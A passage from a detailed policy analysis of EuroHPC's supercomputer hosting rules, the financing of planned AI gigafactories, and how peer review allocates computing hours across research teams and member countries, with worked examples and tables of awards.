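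The five-year wait helps to spread machines across the EU, as the regulation intends. Without it, the countries with the most experienced centres and the largest budgets could win one competition after another, since experience is among the selection criteria. EuroHPC may have to turn down the best site as a result, but the restriction is fairly mild because a supercomputer remains among the fastest for about five years.

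The rule names only high-end and mid-range machines, and the Council did not add AI-optimised ones when it created that category in 2024. The article on AI gigafactories contains no waiting period either. On that wording, a country could host a high-end supercomputer and soon afterwards win an AI-optimised machine or a gigafactory, the facilities now attracting most of the new money.

Countries can also buy into a machine after EuroHPC has chosen the host. The host can invite them once the Commission has agreed. LUMI's consortium, for example, grew from ten countries to eleven. The Council specified that a newcomer's contribution does not change the EU's payment, ownership rights or percentage of the hours.

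This rule protects the EU from dilution. Suppose the EU has paid €150 million of a €300 million total and a new member adds €30 million. If the partners recalculated the shares based on the new total of €330 million, the EU's share of the time would fall from 50% to 45.5%. Under the rule, the EU keeps 50%, and the new member's hours come from the other partners.

In the first example, partners A, B and C might sell a fifth of their 39.42 million GPU-hours to a fourth country. That country would get 7.88 million, leaving A with 18.92 million, B with 9.46 million and C with 3.15 million. The three would presumably use the money to reduce their own costs.

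The result is less fair if the new money pays for extra equipment, because the EU would then receive half of the additional hours without having paid for them. The partners could avoid this by treating the purchase as an upgrade, since the EU's hours on an upgrade depend on what it pays.

### AI gigafactories

Public money plays a smaller part in the AI gigafactories. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), an opinion article by a digital policy group, cites the Commission's estimate that each site will need an investment of at least €4–5 billion. A consortium, usually including private companies, is to build and run each site. The Council of the European Union allowed the EU either to pay up to 17% of the investment in computing equipment or to promise to buy hours worth up to the same amount. One or more states must at least match the EU's contribution.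 The consortium pays for the rest, including all the running costs.

If the EU and the states help pay for the equipment, each side gets a share of the hours proportional to its contribution. Suppose a gigafactory has 100,000 GPUs and its computing equipment costs €4 billion. The EU pays €680 million, the states together pay the same, and the consortium pays the remaining €2.64 billion. At 90% use, the site delivers 788 million GPU-hours a year. The EU gets 134 million, the states together get another 134 million, and the consortium can sell the remaining 520 million. The EU's 17% would give it considerably more hours than its half of JUPITER.

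The second option could give the EU far fewer hours for the same money. Suppose the site also costs €2 billion to run over five years, and the consortium sells hours at their full cost. The consortium then spends €6 billion to produce 3.94 billion GPU-hours, so each hour costs about €1.52. The EU's €680 million buys about 447 million hours. It would have received 670 million by paying towards the equipment, because that formula excludes running costs.

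Investors would probably prefer the second option for the same reason, and a guaranteed customer may also help them borrow. But an advance purchase also exposes the EU to falling GPU prices. If prices drop quickly, it could be paying much more for hours than they cost elsewhere.

Both arrangements last for at least five years. During that time, EuroHPC owns whatever part of the equipment it has paid for. If the consortium later takes over that part, the EU receives its remaining value in further computing time, rather than in money, as with an ordinary supercomputer.

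An existing AI factory can also grow into a gigafactory, in which case the support it has already received counts towards the 17%.

### The search for sites

EuroHPC opened the competition on 30 July 2026. According to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*, it had increased the number of sites to seven after strong interest in an earlier round, and hoped to raise more than €10 billion from public sources and perhaps another €20 billion from private investors. Those sums fit the formula, since the public contribution would be €10.2 billion if all €30 billion went on computing equipment and the EU and the states each paid the maximum 17%.

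Most of that money was still a target. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, put the amount committed at about €1 billion. Under the 2026 regulation, states had to promise their contributions before the competition opened, so either their promises were small or the figure covers only part of the public money.

A national budget can limit the public share, as in Portugal. According to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026), the country was prepared to spend up to €200 million on computing time at a site in Sines, with the same amount coming from EuroHPC. Because the state has to at least match the EU, €200 million would be enough for the full 17% only if the computing equipment cost no more than about €1.2 billion. If the equipment cost €4 billion, each contribution would equal 5% of the cost.

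Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the Commission had received no bids three weeks before the original deadline of 12 November and extended it to 3 December. Companies often submit large tenders at the last moment, so the lack of early bids was not alarming in itself, but the extension suggests that some were having difficulty arranging their financing or partnerships.

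According to Bernhard's *Ausverkauft*, Deutsche Telekom's chief executive, Timotheus Höttges, set conditions for taking part in the gigafactory because the tender promised too little use of it. At the same time, the company was spending almost €250 million to expand its sold-out AI data centre in Munich, so his objection seems to concern the terms of the gigafactory more than the market for AI computing. Even with the maximum public contribution, a consortium that sells hours in proportion to investment has to find customers for two-thirds of its capacity.

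Another German bid, led by the construction company Hochtief, lost Vodafone and the hosting company Ionos around the deadline, according to Seyfferth (2026) in *Vodafone und Ionos verlassen Hochtiefs KI-Konsortium*, which cites the newspaper Handelsblatt. Hochtief can build a data centre, but without a telecoms operator and a cloud provider, its consortium lacks two obvious routes to customers.

As of 5 December 2026, EuroHPC has not announced a winning site. Independent experts must assess the technical plans, and a financial institution must examine whether each business model is viable. The Governing Board then selects the winners. The EU wants the gigafactories operating by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). That leaves about a year and a half for evaluation, contracts and construction.

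## How applications are reviewed and hours awarded

EuroHPC divides the Union share among research teams mainly through peer review of their applications. It took over much of the procedure from PRACE.

### PRACE's procedure

PRACE offered Preparatory Access for tests and Project Access for research that needed large amounts of computing time. According to PRACE, each application had a technical and a scientific assessment, and those that passed were then ranked.

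A technical assessment checks whether a program can use the machine well. A common difficulty is scaling, or how much faster a program runs on more nodes. Suppose a calculation takes 80 hours on one node, 6 hours on 16 nodes and 2.5 hours on 64 nodes. It uses 96 node-hours on 16 nodes but 160 on 64, because the nodes spend more time waiting for data from one another. A team with 40,000 node-hours could do the calculation 416 times on 16 nodes but only 250 times on 64. Reviewers therefore want measurements from the machine itself or a similar one.

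The scientific assessment had one criterion, scientific excellence. PRACE tried to give each successful project all the hours it had requested. This suits a simulation that is useless if it stops halfway, but it leaves less for projects further down the ranking. If ten good projects each ask for 20 million core-hours and the call has 100 million, only the top five get any time. Halving every award would give all ten some time, but applicants would soon start requesting twice what they needed.

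### The handover to EuroHPC

When EuroHPC's first machines opened in 2021, PRACE agreed to run the review of applications for them. Axner (2021), in *EuroHPC JU systems access policies and procedures*, a presentation for Swedish users, explains that EuroHPC's Governing Board adopted the first Access Policy on 5 March 2021 and decided who had a right to the Union share. PRACE helped design the policy, launched the calls and managed the review. Applicants to either scheme used the same website, so the change of owner made little difference to them.

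EuroHPC took over the review of applications from PRACE at the end of 2022. EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems* attributes the change to the growing number of machines EuroHPC owned, and describes PRACE's process as very similar to EuroHPC's. The technical handover took longer. Applicants were still using PRACE's old web address in May 2023, and EuroHPC JU's *Documents* lists a Governing Board decision to approve a contractor for a peer-review platform, published in November 2026.

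Bulgaria also uses a similar procedure for its 65% of Discoverer, a share that EuroHPC does not control. PetaSC, the Bulgarian consortium that runs the machine, based much of its *Access Policy of the Discoverer supercomputer* (2024) on EuroHPC's policy, with the same kinds of access mode and a similar review.

### The general access modes

EuroHPC has four general access modes. Benchmark and Development are for preparation, while Regular and Extreme Scale are for the research itself. The sizes in the table come from *Access to the EuroHPC JU Supercomputers*, a late-2025 overview for Czech users from the National Competence Centre in HPC. The 2026 dates come from IT4Innovations, the Czech centre that runs Karolina.

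| Mode | Award in node-hours | Eligible machines | Cut-off dates in 2026 | Duration | Time to decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark (testing a program's speed and scaling) | 200 to 2,500 | Machines of all sizes | Monthly | 2–3 months | About 2 weeks |
| Development (writing and improving programs) | 800 to 4,500 | Machines of all sizes | Monthly | 6–12 months | About 2 weeks |
| Regular (large research projects) | 20,000 to 1.8 million | LUMI, Leonardo, MareNostrum 5 and smaller machines such as Vega | 30 March, 4 September | 12 months | About 4 months |
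| Extreme Scale (the largest projects) | 100,000 to 3 million | JUPITER, LUMI, Leonardo, MareNostrum 5 | 4 May, 19 October | 12 months | Up to 6 months |

IT4Innovations gives a slightly longer decision time for the two small modes, three weeks from the application. These decisions are quick because the awards are fixed amounts and only technical experts assess the requests, without having to compare projects from different fields, such as chemistry and astrophysics.

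In Regular mode, the request limits vary by machine. The Czech overview lists 309,181 node-hours on LUMI's GPU partition, with a minimum request of 20,000 and a maximum of 150,000. At most 15 projects could get time there, and two projects at the maximum would use almost all of it. The 1.8 million in the table is possible only on machines with no such maximum.

Extreme Scale has had far more time on the large machines than Regular access has. According to *EuroHPC JU Calls for Access & Peer-Review* (Meštrović, 2023), a presentation by a EuroHPC programme officer, EuroHPC offered 7.76 million node-hours on LUMI's GPU part to Extreme Scale applicants and 0.74 million to Regular applicants. The minimum Extreme Scale request there was 775,000 node-hours, a tenth of the offer, so at most ten projects could succeed. EuroHPC has since opened Extreme Scale to smaller projects, as the lower minimum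 in the table shows.

EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025) caps the AI modes at 55% of the Union share, with up to 30% for industrial AI projects and up to 25% for AI in science. This leaves at least 45% for the four general modes and any time EuroHPC sells or sets aside for special purposes. By comparison, PetaSC gives 60–80% of Bulgaria's hours to Regular Access and a few percent each to Benchmark and Development.

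### From application to ranking

A hypothetical team of materials scientists needs 40,000 node-hours on LUMI's GPU partition. It applies for Benchmark Access by 1 January 2026, gets access in mid-January and measures how its program scales. It then has until 30 March to submit a Regular application.

Applicants describe the science and, according to Meštrović, also submit a justification of the hours they request, performance measurements, a data management plan, milestones and a staffing plan. The lead applicant, or principal investigator, includes a CV and a record of earlier work.

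EuroHPC first checks administrative requirements, such as whether the team's country is eligible. Technical experts, including representatives of the computing centres, then assess whether the program can run as planned. A program written for Nvidia chips, for instance, may not be ready for LUMI's AMD chips.

Applications that pass go to scientific experts. In Regular mode, an expert called a rapporteur writes an assessment of the proposal for a panel in its field. The materials team would compete first with other projects in chemistry, materials and solid-state physics. A cross-domain panel, which EuroHPC calls the super panel, then considers proposals from all fields together. This is probably the hardest part of the review, since few people can compare a new battery material with a simulation of colliding stars, and one field's panel may grade more generously than another's.

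The Extreme Scale procedure adds a separate scientific evaluation and a response phase, in which applicants can answer the reviewers before the rapporteurs report. A central committee then compares the proposals. The chance to reply matters more here because a reviewer's misunderstanding could lose a team millions of node-hours, and the next cut-off date is about half a year away.

For both modes, EuroHPC has replaced PRACE's single criterion with three: excellence; innovation and impact; and quality and efficiency of implementation. Under the 2023 rules, reviewers graded each from 0 to 5. A proposal needed at least 3 on every criterion and at least 10 in total, so three grades of 3 were not enough.

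The change can alter how proposals rank. A proposal with 5 for excellence and 3 for each of the other two criteria gets 11 points, while one with 4 for all three gets 12 and ranks higher, although PRACE would presumably have preferred the first. EuroHPC's criteria favour projects with practical uses and solid plans more than PRACE's did. Whether that is an improvement depends on the purpose of a public supercomputer, but giving implementation some weight is easy to defend, because hours awarded to a project that cannot use them are wasted, however good its science.

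Applicants also compete in separate tracks. In 2023, EuroHPC reserved 75% of the computing time for academic science, 20% for projects led by industry and 5% for those led by public administrations. An industry proposal with 10 points could therefore win hours while an academic one with 12 missed out.

### From ranking to first job

A resource allocation panel turns the ranking into awards. In Meštrović's example, five applicants request a total of 200 million core-hours on a machine with 80 million available. The top two, with 15 and 14 points, request 20 million and 60 million and get everything. The third passes with 10 points and requests 70 million, but gets nothing because the first two awards use all the available time. The last two fail, with 8 and 7 points.

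If the second proposal had been for only 50 million core-hours, 10 million would have been left over, much less than the third one needed. The panel would have had to choose between making a partial award and leaving the hours unallocated. PetaSC's policy explicitly allows its panel to cut awards.

EuroHPC's Governing Board then adopts the list, and EuroHPC informs the applicants. The centre that hosts the machine creates the accounts. According to HPC Vega's *EuroHPC Access*, the support team at Vega, in Slovenia, asks the applicant for a signed data protection form and a public key, which lets the machine recognise the user at login. Once the account works, the applicant's team can queue its first job.

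If everything went to plan, the materials team would have an answer by the end of July 2026, seven months after its Benchmark application. When the year of access ends, Vega's users have one month to move their data elsewhere and cannot run jobs during that time. They must also send EuroHPC a final report within three months of completing the allocation. HPC Vega warns that if they don't, EuroHPC may refuse future proposals from any member of the group.

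### The Access Resource Committee

The Access Resource Committee now handles the scientific side of the review. A committee of that name was already ranking Regular applications in 2025 (EuroHPC JU, 2025), but EuroHPC formally established it only in 2026. The Executive Director, who manages EuroHPC from day to day, appointed its 91 members on 25 August (EuroHPC JU, *The Access Resource Committee Bureau holds inaugural meeting*, 2026). They serve two-year terms, renewable once.

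A smaller Bureau of at most 22 members coordinates the work. It has experts from each active scientific field and from industry and the public sector. It adopted the committee's rules of procedure at its first meeting, on 18 September 2026. The Bureau also keeps in touch with users and helps EuroHPC identify flagship projects and scientific trends.

The committee helps plan the calls, match experts with applications, set priorities among proposals and allocate the hours. Its remit covers AI and quantum computers as well as ordinary supercomputers. The Governing Board controls the Access Policy, which it had amended three times by 2024, and gives final approval to awards. It can also grant a small amount of time without a call, for example in an emergency.

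Members sit on the committee in a personal capacity, independently of their employers and of the Participating States. This matters because the states on the Governing Board have an interest in their own researchers' success. A German member is supposed to judge a proposal from Jülich like any other. Members can still have conflicts of interest, because the people best qualified to judge a very large simulation often run such simulations themselves and may compete with the applicant for the same hours.

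### How much of the demand EuroHPC meets

Applicants' chances depend on oversubscription, or how far their total requests exceed the time available on a machine. EuroHPC JU describes its calls as highly competitive in the announcement of its *EuroHPC Access Calls Webinar* (2026). Meštrović's figures for the December 2022 Extreme Scale cut-off show how much oversubscription varied between machines.

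| Machine | Requested (million core-hours) | Offered | Awarded | Requested ÷ offered | Awarded ÷ requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardo, GPU part | 464 | 189 | 200 | 2.5 | 43% |
| LUMI, GPU part | 1,753 | 689 | 689 | 2.5 | 39% |
| LUMI, general-purpose part | 1,071 | 827 | 759 | 1.3 | 71% |
| Total | 3,288 | 1,705 | 1,648 | 1.9 | 50% |

The total is only a rough guide, because a core-hour on a GPU node includes time on the GPUs and is worth far more than one on a general-purpose node. Applicants asked for 2.5 times the available GPU time, but only 1.3 times what was available on LUMI's general-purpose nodes. The GPU ratios fall within the range that IDC found at leading centres in PRACE's time.

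EuroHPC awarded 68 million fewer core-hours on LUMI's general-purpose part than it had offered, even though it turned down requests for 312 million. The rejected proposals had probably failed the review or were too large to fit in the hours left. A larger machine would therefore not have helped every unsuccessful applicant.

The Regular cut-offs from December 2021 to November 2022 awarded 1.56 billion core-hours on five machines, slightly less than the single Extreme Scale cut-off. LUMI supplied 49% of this time and Vega 25%. Neither these totals nor PRACE's maximum of 60 projects per call shows the success rate, because neither includes what applicants requested.

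Even good data on hours would not show what share of projects receive time. If one team requests 90 million core-hours and nine teams request 10 million each, EuroHPC can meet half the demand by funding one applicant or nine. Requested hours also differ from what researchers need. Some teams may ask for extra in case the panel cuts their award, others don't apply because they expect to lose, and minimum award sizes exclude small projects.

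The shortage persists in at least part of the system. In its call for AI projects in science, EuroHPC JU warns that high demand may make parts of some machines unavailable and advises applicants to choose others. Teams can do this only if their programs run on the alternatives.

A study cited in a document from the Council of the EU found EuroHPC particularly effective at giving European researchers, companies and public bodies access to supercomputers. That finding is about the programme as a whole and doesn't resolve the more specific complaints about how the review works.

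### Slow decisions

A team that missed the Regular cut-off on 5 September 2025 had to wait until 30 March 2026 to apply, and then about four months for a decision. Nearly eleven months could pass between having an idea and starting the calculations. A doctoral student might lose a quarter or a third of the time for a thesis.

Regular Access had three cut-offs a year in 2022, according to *EuroHPC Regular Access Call is Open* (2022) by ENCCS, Sweden's competence centre, and still had three in 2023. With a four-month review, a team that just missed a cut-off then waited about eight months for a decision. Moving to two cut-offs saves reviewers work and lets them compare more proposals at once, but teams that narrowly miss a deadline wait longer.

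In its 2025 Regular call, EuroHPC promised access within four months of the cut-off, but decisions on the September round were not due until the end of February 2026, almost six months after the cut-off. The spring round was closer to the target, with decisions due at the end of July and access from 15 August.

The Extreme Scale round of May 2026 seems to have run late as well. EuroHPC JU planned to announce the results at the end of September and start the projects on 1 October. The Governing Board's decision on the eighth Extreme Scale cut-off, which appears to be this one, came out on 17 November. The Board may have decided some time before publishing, so the delay to the projects is uncertain.

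National allocation may be faster. Maj and Ciżnicki (2025), in *EuroHPC Joint Undertaking resources for Polish researchers*, write that Poland's system for distributing its share of LUMI involves less administrative delay than EuroHPC's. They give no processing times, and both work at Polish computing centres. Poland also holds only two calls a year for its larger LUMI grants, so a team that misses a deadline may wait as long as it would with EuroHPC. PetaSC aims to complete a Regular review in two months, but it allocates only one machine.

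The largest awards arguably deserve a careful review. If LUMI's cost is spread over a five-year life, 3 million node-hours on four-GPU nodes are worth roughly €5 million, and a six-month wait is not unusual for a public grant of that size. It is harder to justify the wait of about four months for a Regular project with 20,000 node-hours, which are worth about €34,000 on the same basis.

EuroHPC could probably speed up the smaller Regular awards without much risk. It has already decided some AI applications without panel meetings, by giving a fixed amount of computing time to every proposal above the threshold. This works only when there are enough hours for all the proposals that pass, because otherwise someone has to rank them.

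### Established groups and programs that already scale

The application favours experienced teams. Guidance from the University of Stuttgart describes proposals of around ten pages that require detailed knowledge of a program's algorithms, parallel performance, memory use and communication between nodes. A group with its own computing specialist can write such a proposal fairly easily, but a biologist with a promising method and no such colleague may not know where to start.

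EuroHPC also asks for the principal investigator's record, so it presumably counts for something. A less obvious obstacle was EuroHPC's 2023 rule that the principal investigator's employment contract had to run for more than three months after the end of the allocation. With a four-month review and a one-year allocation, a Regular applicant needed a contract with more than 19 months left at the cut-off date. For Extreme Scale, the figure was 21 months. Many early-career researchers have contracts of two or three years and would qualify only near the beginning, before they had built much of a record. They could still join a project led by someone with a permanent post.

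The distribution of awards across fields fits the concern about scaling but doesn't prove it. Computational physics won 56% of the awarded Extreme Scale projects in December 2022, against 28% in the Regular rounds of the preceding year. The life sciences won 15% of the Regular awards and none of the Extreme Scale ones. Physicists have used large parallel machines for decades, so their programs may have been better prepared. Physicists may also have submitted most of the applications. EuroHPC would need to publish success rates by field, career stage and earlier awards, ideally for proposals with similar grades, before anyone could show bias.

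The best defence of the technical requirements is that inefficient programs waste computer time that others could use. In the earlier scaling example, running on 64 nodes instead of 16 completed 40% fewer calculations for the same award. Some inefficiency is acceptable when scientists need a result quickly or the problem does not fit on fewer nodes, but reviewers need the measurements to judge this.

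EuroHPC also helps newcomers prepare to apply. They can use Benchmark Access to collect performance data and Development Access to improve their programs, and neither requires a scientific review. EuroHPC's EPICURE project offers free help with optimisation, and the 2026 webinar gave applicants advice from reviewers and technical experts. These measures make applying easier, but a newcomer still spends months on preparation that an established group has already done.

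A small award can also be enough for good research. Maj and Ciżnicki describe a Polish team led by Agnieszka Janiuk that received 15,000 node-hours on LUMI through Development Access. The team's paper on simulations of merging and collapsing stars won a best paper award at EuroHPC's 2024 user conference. The example supports small allocations more than it answers the criticism, because Janiuk was already a professor in a field with a long tradition of simulation.

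### Reviewing funded science twice

Many applicants already have a research grant, so EuroHPC's reviewers judge science that a grant panel has already judged. If a team has a 20% chance of winning the grant and then a 50% chance of winning computing time, one team in ten gets both. A team with the grant but no computing time may have to pay its staff to wait, reduce the project or look for time elsewhere.

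The second review is partly redundant but still useful. A grant panel decides whether a project deserves money, often without checking whether it needs 40,000 node-hours or would run as well on 10,000. EuroHPC also has to choose between projects funded by different agencies with different standards. If every grant guaranteed computing time, the agencies could promise more hours than the machines have.

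A narrower review would address most of these concerns. EuroHPC could accept the grant panel's opinion of the science and assess only the technical plan and the number of hours. It already goes further for AI projects in science, where applications from EU-funded research projects pass without further evaluation and have priority. Regular and Extreme Scale applicants still face the full scientific review, and the only obvious reason to treat them differently is that their awards can be much larger.

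Giving funded projects priority also has drawbacks. Researchers without a grant fall behind in the queue, and a grant panel's mistakes carry over into the allocation of computing time. An independent review by EuroHPC can give a second chance to a group whose funding application narrowly failed.

### Unused hours

Teams don't always use the hours they win. A doctoral student may leave, a program may turn out to have an error, or preparation may take half the year. As a result, a machine may be partly idle in March and in heavy demand in December.

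Centres can compensate for unused hours by awarding more than they have. If teams typically use 90% of their allocations, a centre can award 111 million hours and expect them to use 100 million. PetaSC's policy allows this within limits. EuroHPC awarded 6% more time on Leonardo than it had offered in December 2022, possibly for the same reason. If every team uses its full award, some will wait longer in the queue and may not finish before their allocations expire.

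Another option is to penalize underuse. PetaSC treats significant unexplained underuse as misuse and considers it when the same group applies again. This discourages inflated requests, but it can also encourage a team to run low-value calculations near the end of the year to protect its record. Taking back part of an allocation after several months of low use would avoid this problem, since another team could still use the time.

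Maj and Ciżnicki explain that EuroHPC's 2025 policy allows Regular and Extreme Scale projects one extension each of up to three months, which can add up to 20% of the node-hours originally awarded. Benchmark and Development projects cannot be extended, so a team that needs more preparation has to apply again.

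## Scientific merit or a fair return to each country

Reviewers rank proposals on merit, without considering how much each applicant's country has paid, and the best proposals get the hours. Under fair return, often called *juste retour*, each country gets benefits in proportion to its payments. The two principles give the same result only if each country's share of the good proposals matches its share of the payments.

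Suppose countries A and B each pay 40% of the cost of a pool of 100 million GPU-hours, and country C pays 20%. Six teams each request 20 million hours, so only five can succeed.

| Proposal | Points | Hours by merit (millions) | Hours by fair return (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's first | 15 | 20 | 20 |
| A's first | 14 | 20 | 20 |
| B's second | 13 | 20 | 20 |
| B's third | 12 | 20 | 0 |
| A's second | 11 | 20 | 20 |
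| C's only one | 10 | 0 | 20 |

Country A gets 40 million hours under either rule. If hours are allocated by merit, B gets 60 million and C gets none, even though C paid. Under fair return, C gets its 20 million hours, but its project, which scored 10 points, replaces one that scored 12. The loss is small if both projects are good, but large if C's project is poor.

The European Space Agency (ESA) is the best-known European example of fair return. It calculates a return coefficient for each member state by dividing the state's share of industrial contracts by its share of contributions. A country that pays 8% and whose companies win 6% of the contracts has a coefficient of 0.75, and ESA tries to steer more work towards countries that fall too far behind. Balancing returns is easier with contracts than with computing time, because companies in ten countries can build different parts of one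 satellite and ESA can make up a shortfall in later years. But a simulation that needs 30 million hours cannot run on C's 20 million, and C cannot save this year's hours for the next.

### The case for merit

Awarding computer time by merit makes sense if reviewers can recognise the better proposals and if countries that win nothing still benefit from the results. For published science, it is fairly plausible that they do benefit. In the 2021 regulation, the Council of the European Union required users of EuroHPC machines to openly share what they learn, with an exception for small companies working on their own innovations. A researcher in Athens can therefore read what a Danish team calculated in Finland. The team's skills are harder to share, because the students who learned to run a program on hundreds of nodes are in Denmark.

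Reviewers can probably tell an excellent proposal from a poor one, but they are less reliable near the cut-off, where a one-point difference may depend on which experts read the application. After its sixth call, PRACE rejected a growing number of proposals that had passed its threshold for scientific excellence (PRACE, 2023). When good proposals need more hours than are available, choosing among them partly by country lowers scientific quality only slightly.

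The more serious objection is that allocating time by merit favours countries with strong computing groups. A group that wins time gets publications and performance data, which help it win again, so a small lead can grow over several rounds. PRACE's statistics are somewhat reassuring, since fewer than half of the lead researchers who applied in its two calls of 2021 had applied before. But a first-time applicant could belong to an established group in a country that regularly won.

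### The case for a fair return

Governments have to justify their spending at home. If a country pays for a fifth of a machine and its researchers get a twentieth of the hours, its finance ministry has a good argument for paying less next time. A guaranteed return removes that argument and prevents the free riding that PRACE allowed.

PRACE's history only partly supports the fear that countries that pay will leave. It guaranteed the hosts nothing in return, yet all four original hosts renewed their contributions for its second phase, so they evidently thought the exchange was worthwhile. But the first commitments began to run out at the 10th call, and the new ones started only with the 14th. Between those calls, the supply of hours fell and requests reached five times what was available.

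The main drawback of fair return is that it divides computer time by country, so researchers compete only with others from their own country. A small country may have three excellent proposals one year and none the next. In a year without any, it has to support weak projects or leave hours unused.

EuroHPC has had a similar problem with its research grants, which fund software and processor development. In many of these grants the EU covers half the costs, and each state can add money for participants on its own territory. A state can also veto the use of its money for its own applicants. This is close to fair return, since national money stays in the country. The European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the Horizon Europe Framework Programme for Research and Innovation* (2025) found that the national procedures caused long delays. It also reported problems with "negative national priorities",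 which appear to be topics that a state refuses to fund.

The figures in EuroHPC JU's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2022* (2023) fit that complaint. In two 2020 calls where the EU paid half, applicants waited an average of 311 and 303 days between hearing the result and signing the grant agreement. In a third 2020 call, where the EU paid everything, the wait was 208 days. The three calls led to only four projects, so the difference could have other causes.

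### How EuroHPC combines the two

EuroHPC applies both principles to computing time on the same machine. States award their hours under national rules, as a fair return on their payments, while EuroHPC awards the Union share by merit. EuroHPC's calls receive 35% of the capacity of Karolina, the Czech machine, according to IT4Innovations' *Karolina supercomputer users celebrate success at EuroHPC User Days 2025* (2025). Özgür Uğur of the Turkish company NewMind AI, who got time through these calls, won a best paper award for work on legal AI tools.

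The Union share of a supercomputer cannot exceed half, so at least half of the hours are always allocated according to what each country paid. EuroHPC is therefore mainly a fair-return scheme, though it also awards many hours by competition.

This is a sensible compromise. The national hours guarantee each paying state a return on its money, so the European competition does not have to satisfy every government. A country with inexperienced groups can train them on its own hours before they compete with the rest of Europe. The arrangement does less for a country that has not paid for a share in any machine, since its researchers can get time only through the competition. It also limits the best projects, because a team that needs more time than the Union share can offer may not get it, even if the host country is using its half of the same machine for weaker work.

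### Where PRACE's hours went

PRACE awarded 62% of its computing resources to projects whose lead researcher worked in a different country from the machine. It concluded that the location of a researcher's institution did not affect the chances of success.

That conclusion does not follow. Suppose five hosts supply equal amounts of time, researchers in each host country win 16% of it, and the remaining 20% goes to other countries. If projects were assigned to machines regardless of location, host-country researchers would get only a fifth of their time on their home machine, and foreign projects would get 84% of the hours. The real shares were unequal, but they would have to be very unequal to bring the foreign share down to 62%.

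Researchers therefore seem to have used machines in their own countries more often than chance would predict. The most likely reason is that they applied for machines they already knew. To rule out favouritism, PRACE would have to compare the success rates of local and foreign applicants for the same machine.

The 62% also doesn't measure what the hosts lost, because their researchers won time abroad too. In the earlier example of four hosts, foreigners could use 80% of the time a host gave, but the host's net loss was only 20%.

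Individual calls have had winners from a fairly wide range of countries. Researchers in 15 European countries led the 59 projects newly awarded in the 14th call, according to Science|Business' *PRACE’s 14th call drives forward broad range of research*. Scientific Computing World's *PRACE awards 2.45 billion core hours for research proposals* reports that the 21st call had 51 winning projects, led from 16 countries.

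The hosts still did well. Spain supplied more time than any other country in the 15th call, and its researchers won 11 of the 46 awards, totalling more than 400 million core-hours, according to BSC's *Spain becomes the country that allocates more calculation hours to European science*. One turbulence project in Madrid received 122 million. If it had narrowly missed the cut-off, Spain's total would have been almost a third lower. A single call is therefore a poor basis for judging whether a country gets a fair return.

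Host countries also supplied many of the applicants. PRACE ran a special call for COVID-19 research from March 2020 to March 2021 and received 90 proposals from 22 countries. Italy sent 26, Spain 19, France 8 and Germany 6, so about two-thirds came from the four original hosts.

### Where EuroHPC's awards went

The overview in EuroHPC's activity report for 2022 lists 50 projects with about 875 million core-hours and groups them by scientific field. Guerreiro's *EuroHPC JU State of Play on Available Systems & Access Calls* (2024), a presentation by a member of EuroHPC's peer-review team, gives figures by country for applications for Regular, Extreme Scale and AI access up to November 2024.

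| Country of the lead researcher | EuroHPC machine in operation there | Applications | Awards | Share of all awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Yes | 92 | 73 | 25% |
| Spain | Yes | 46 | 31 | 11% |
| Germany | No | 42 | 28 | 10% |
| Sweden | No | 38 | 24 | 8% |
| France | No | 35 | 23 | 8% |
| Portugal | Yes | 19 | 13 | 4% |
| Denmark | No | 13 | 12 | 4% |
| Finland | Yes | 10 | 4 | 1% |
| Poland | No | 5 | 0 | 0% |
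| Czechia, Luxembourg and Slovenia | Yes | 4 | 1 | under 1% |
| 18 other countries | No | 123 | 80 | 28% |
| Total | | 427 | 289 | 100% |

Bulgaria, the eighth country with a working machine, does not appear in the figures. Researchers in the eight host countries led 42% of the winning projects, and Italy accounts for most of that. The other 58% came from countries without a EuroHPC machine, so they must have run abroad. The true share run abroad is higher, because some Italians, for example, will have used LUMI. EuroHPC's share is therefore at least close to PRACE's 62%, although PRACE's figure measures computing resources, not projects.

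Hosting a machine did not guarantee success. Finland hosts LUMI, and its researchers won four awards. All eight applications from Swiss researchers succeeded, although Switzerland is not among the 35 Participating States in the Commission's evaluation.

Italy leads mostly because it submitted more applications. It won 45 more projects than Germany, the largest contributor to the EU budget. If both countries had succeeded at the overall rate of 68%, the gap would still have been 34 projects. German researchers may have applied less often because they already had large national machines.

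The numbers for central and eastern Europe are more worrying. The eleven countries from the region that have joined the EU since 2004 have about 100 million inhabitants. Their researchers applied much less often than Italians did, and only ten of their 26 applications (38%) won time. This pattern is what one would expect if selecting on merit favours established groups.

There are some innocent explanations. Three rounds were still under review in November 2024, so some applications without an award were still pending. Bulgaria, Czechia and Slovenia control most of the hours on their own machines, and Poland has a share of LUMI, which gives their researchers less reason to enter a European competition. But national hours cannot explain everything, because Norway also has a share of LUMI and its researchers won time with eight of their nine applications.

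### Counting a country's awards

The number of projects a country wins is a poor guide to how much computing time it receives. In Guerreiro's figures, the 75 Extreme Scale projects received 63 million of the 90 million node-hours, an average of 840,000 each. The 189 Regular projects averaged about 138,000. A country with ten Extreme Scale awards could therefore have six times as much computing time as one with ten Regular awards.

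Crediting each project to its lead researcher's country also ignores the rest of the team. In its statistics by country, PRACE gave 30% of a project to the lead researcher's country and divided the other 70% equally among the participating centres. If a German leads a project with partners in Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States, each of the four centres counts for 17.5%, so Germany gets 47.5% in total instead of 100%.

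PRACE's method counts two departments of one university as two centres, so if the Spanish partner brought in a second department, Spain's share would rise from 17.5% to 28% and Germany's would fall to 44%. Both methods also go by the institution's location, so a Polish physicist working in Munich counts as German.

To compare hours across machines, PRACE weighted them by Linpack speed, although it acknowledged the test's weaknesses and appointed a working group to develop a better one.

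EuroHPC could easily publish much better figures. It already publishes the Governing Board's decisions on each call and a list of awarded projects. Adding the hours and every partner's country would answer most of these questions. The Commission also recommended making EuroHPC's project data easier to retrieve and analyse. The need has grown, since EuroHPC JU's *Five years EuroHPC Joint Undertaking* (2025) puts the total at 2,334 projects and more than 145 million node-hours.

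Even complete figures on hours would not be enough to calculate a return coefficient like ESA's. The EU budget pays for the Union share, so someone would first have to decide how much of that money each country contributed.

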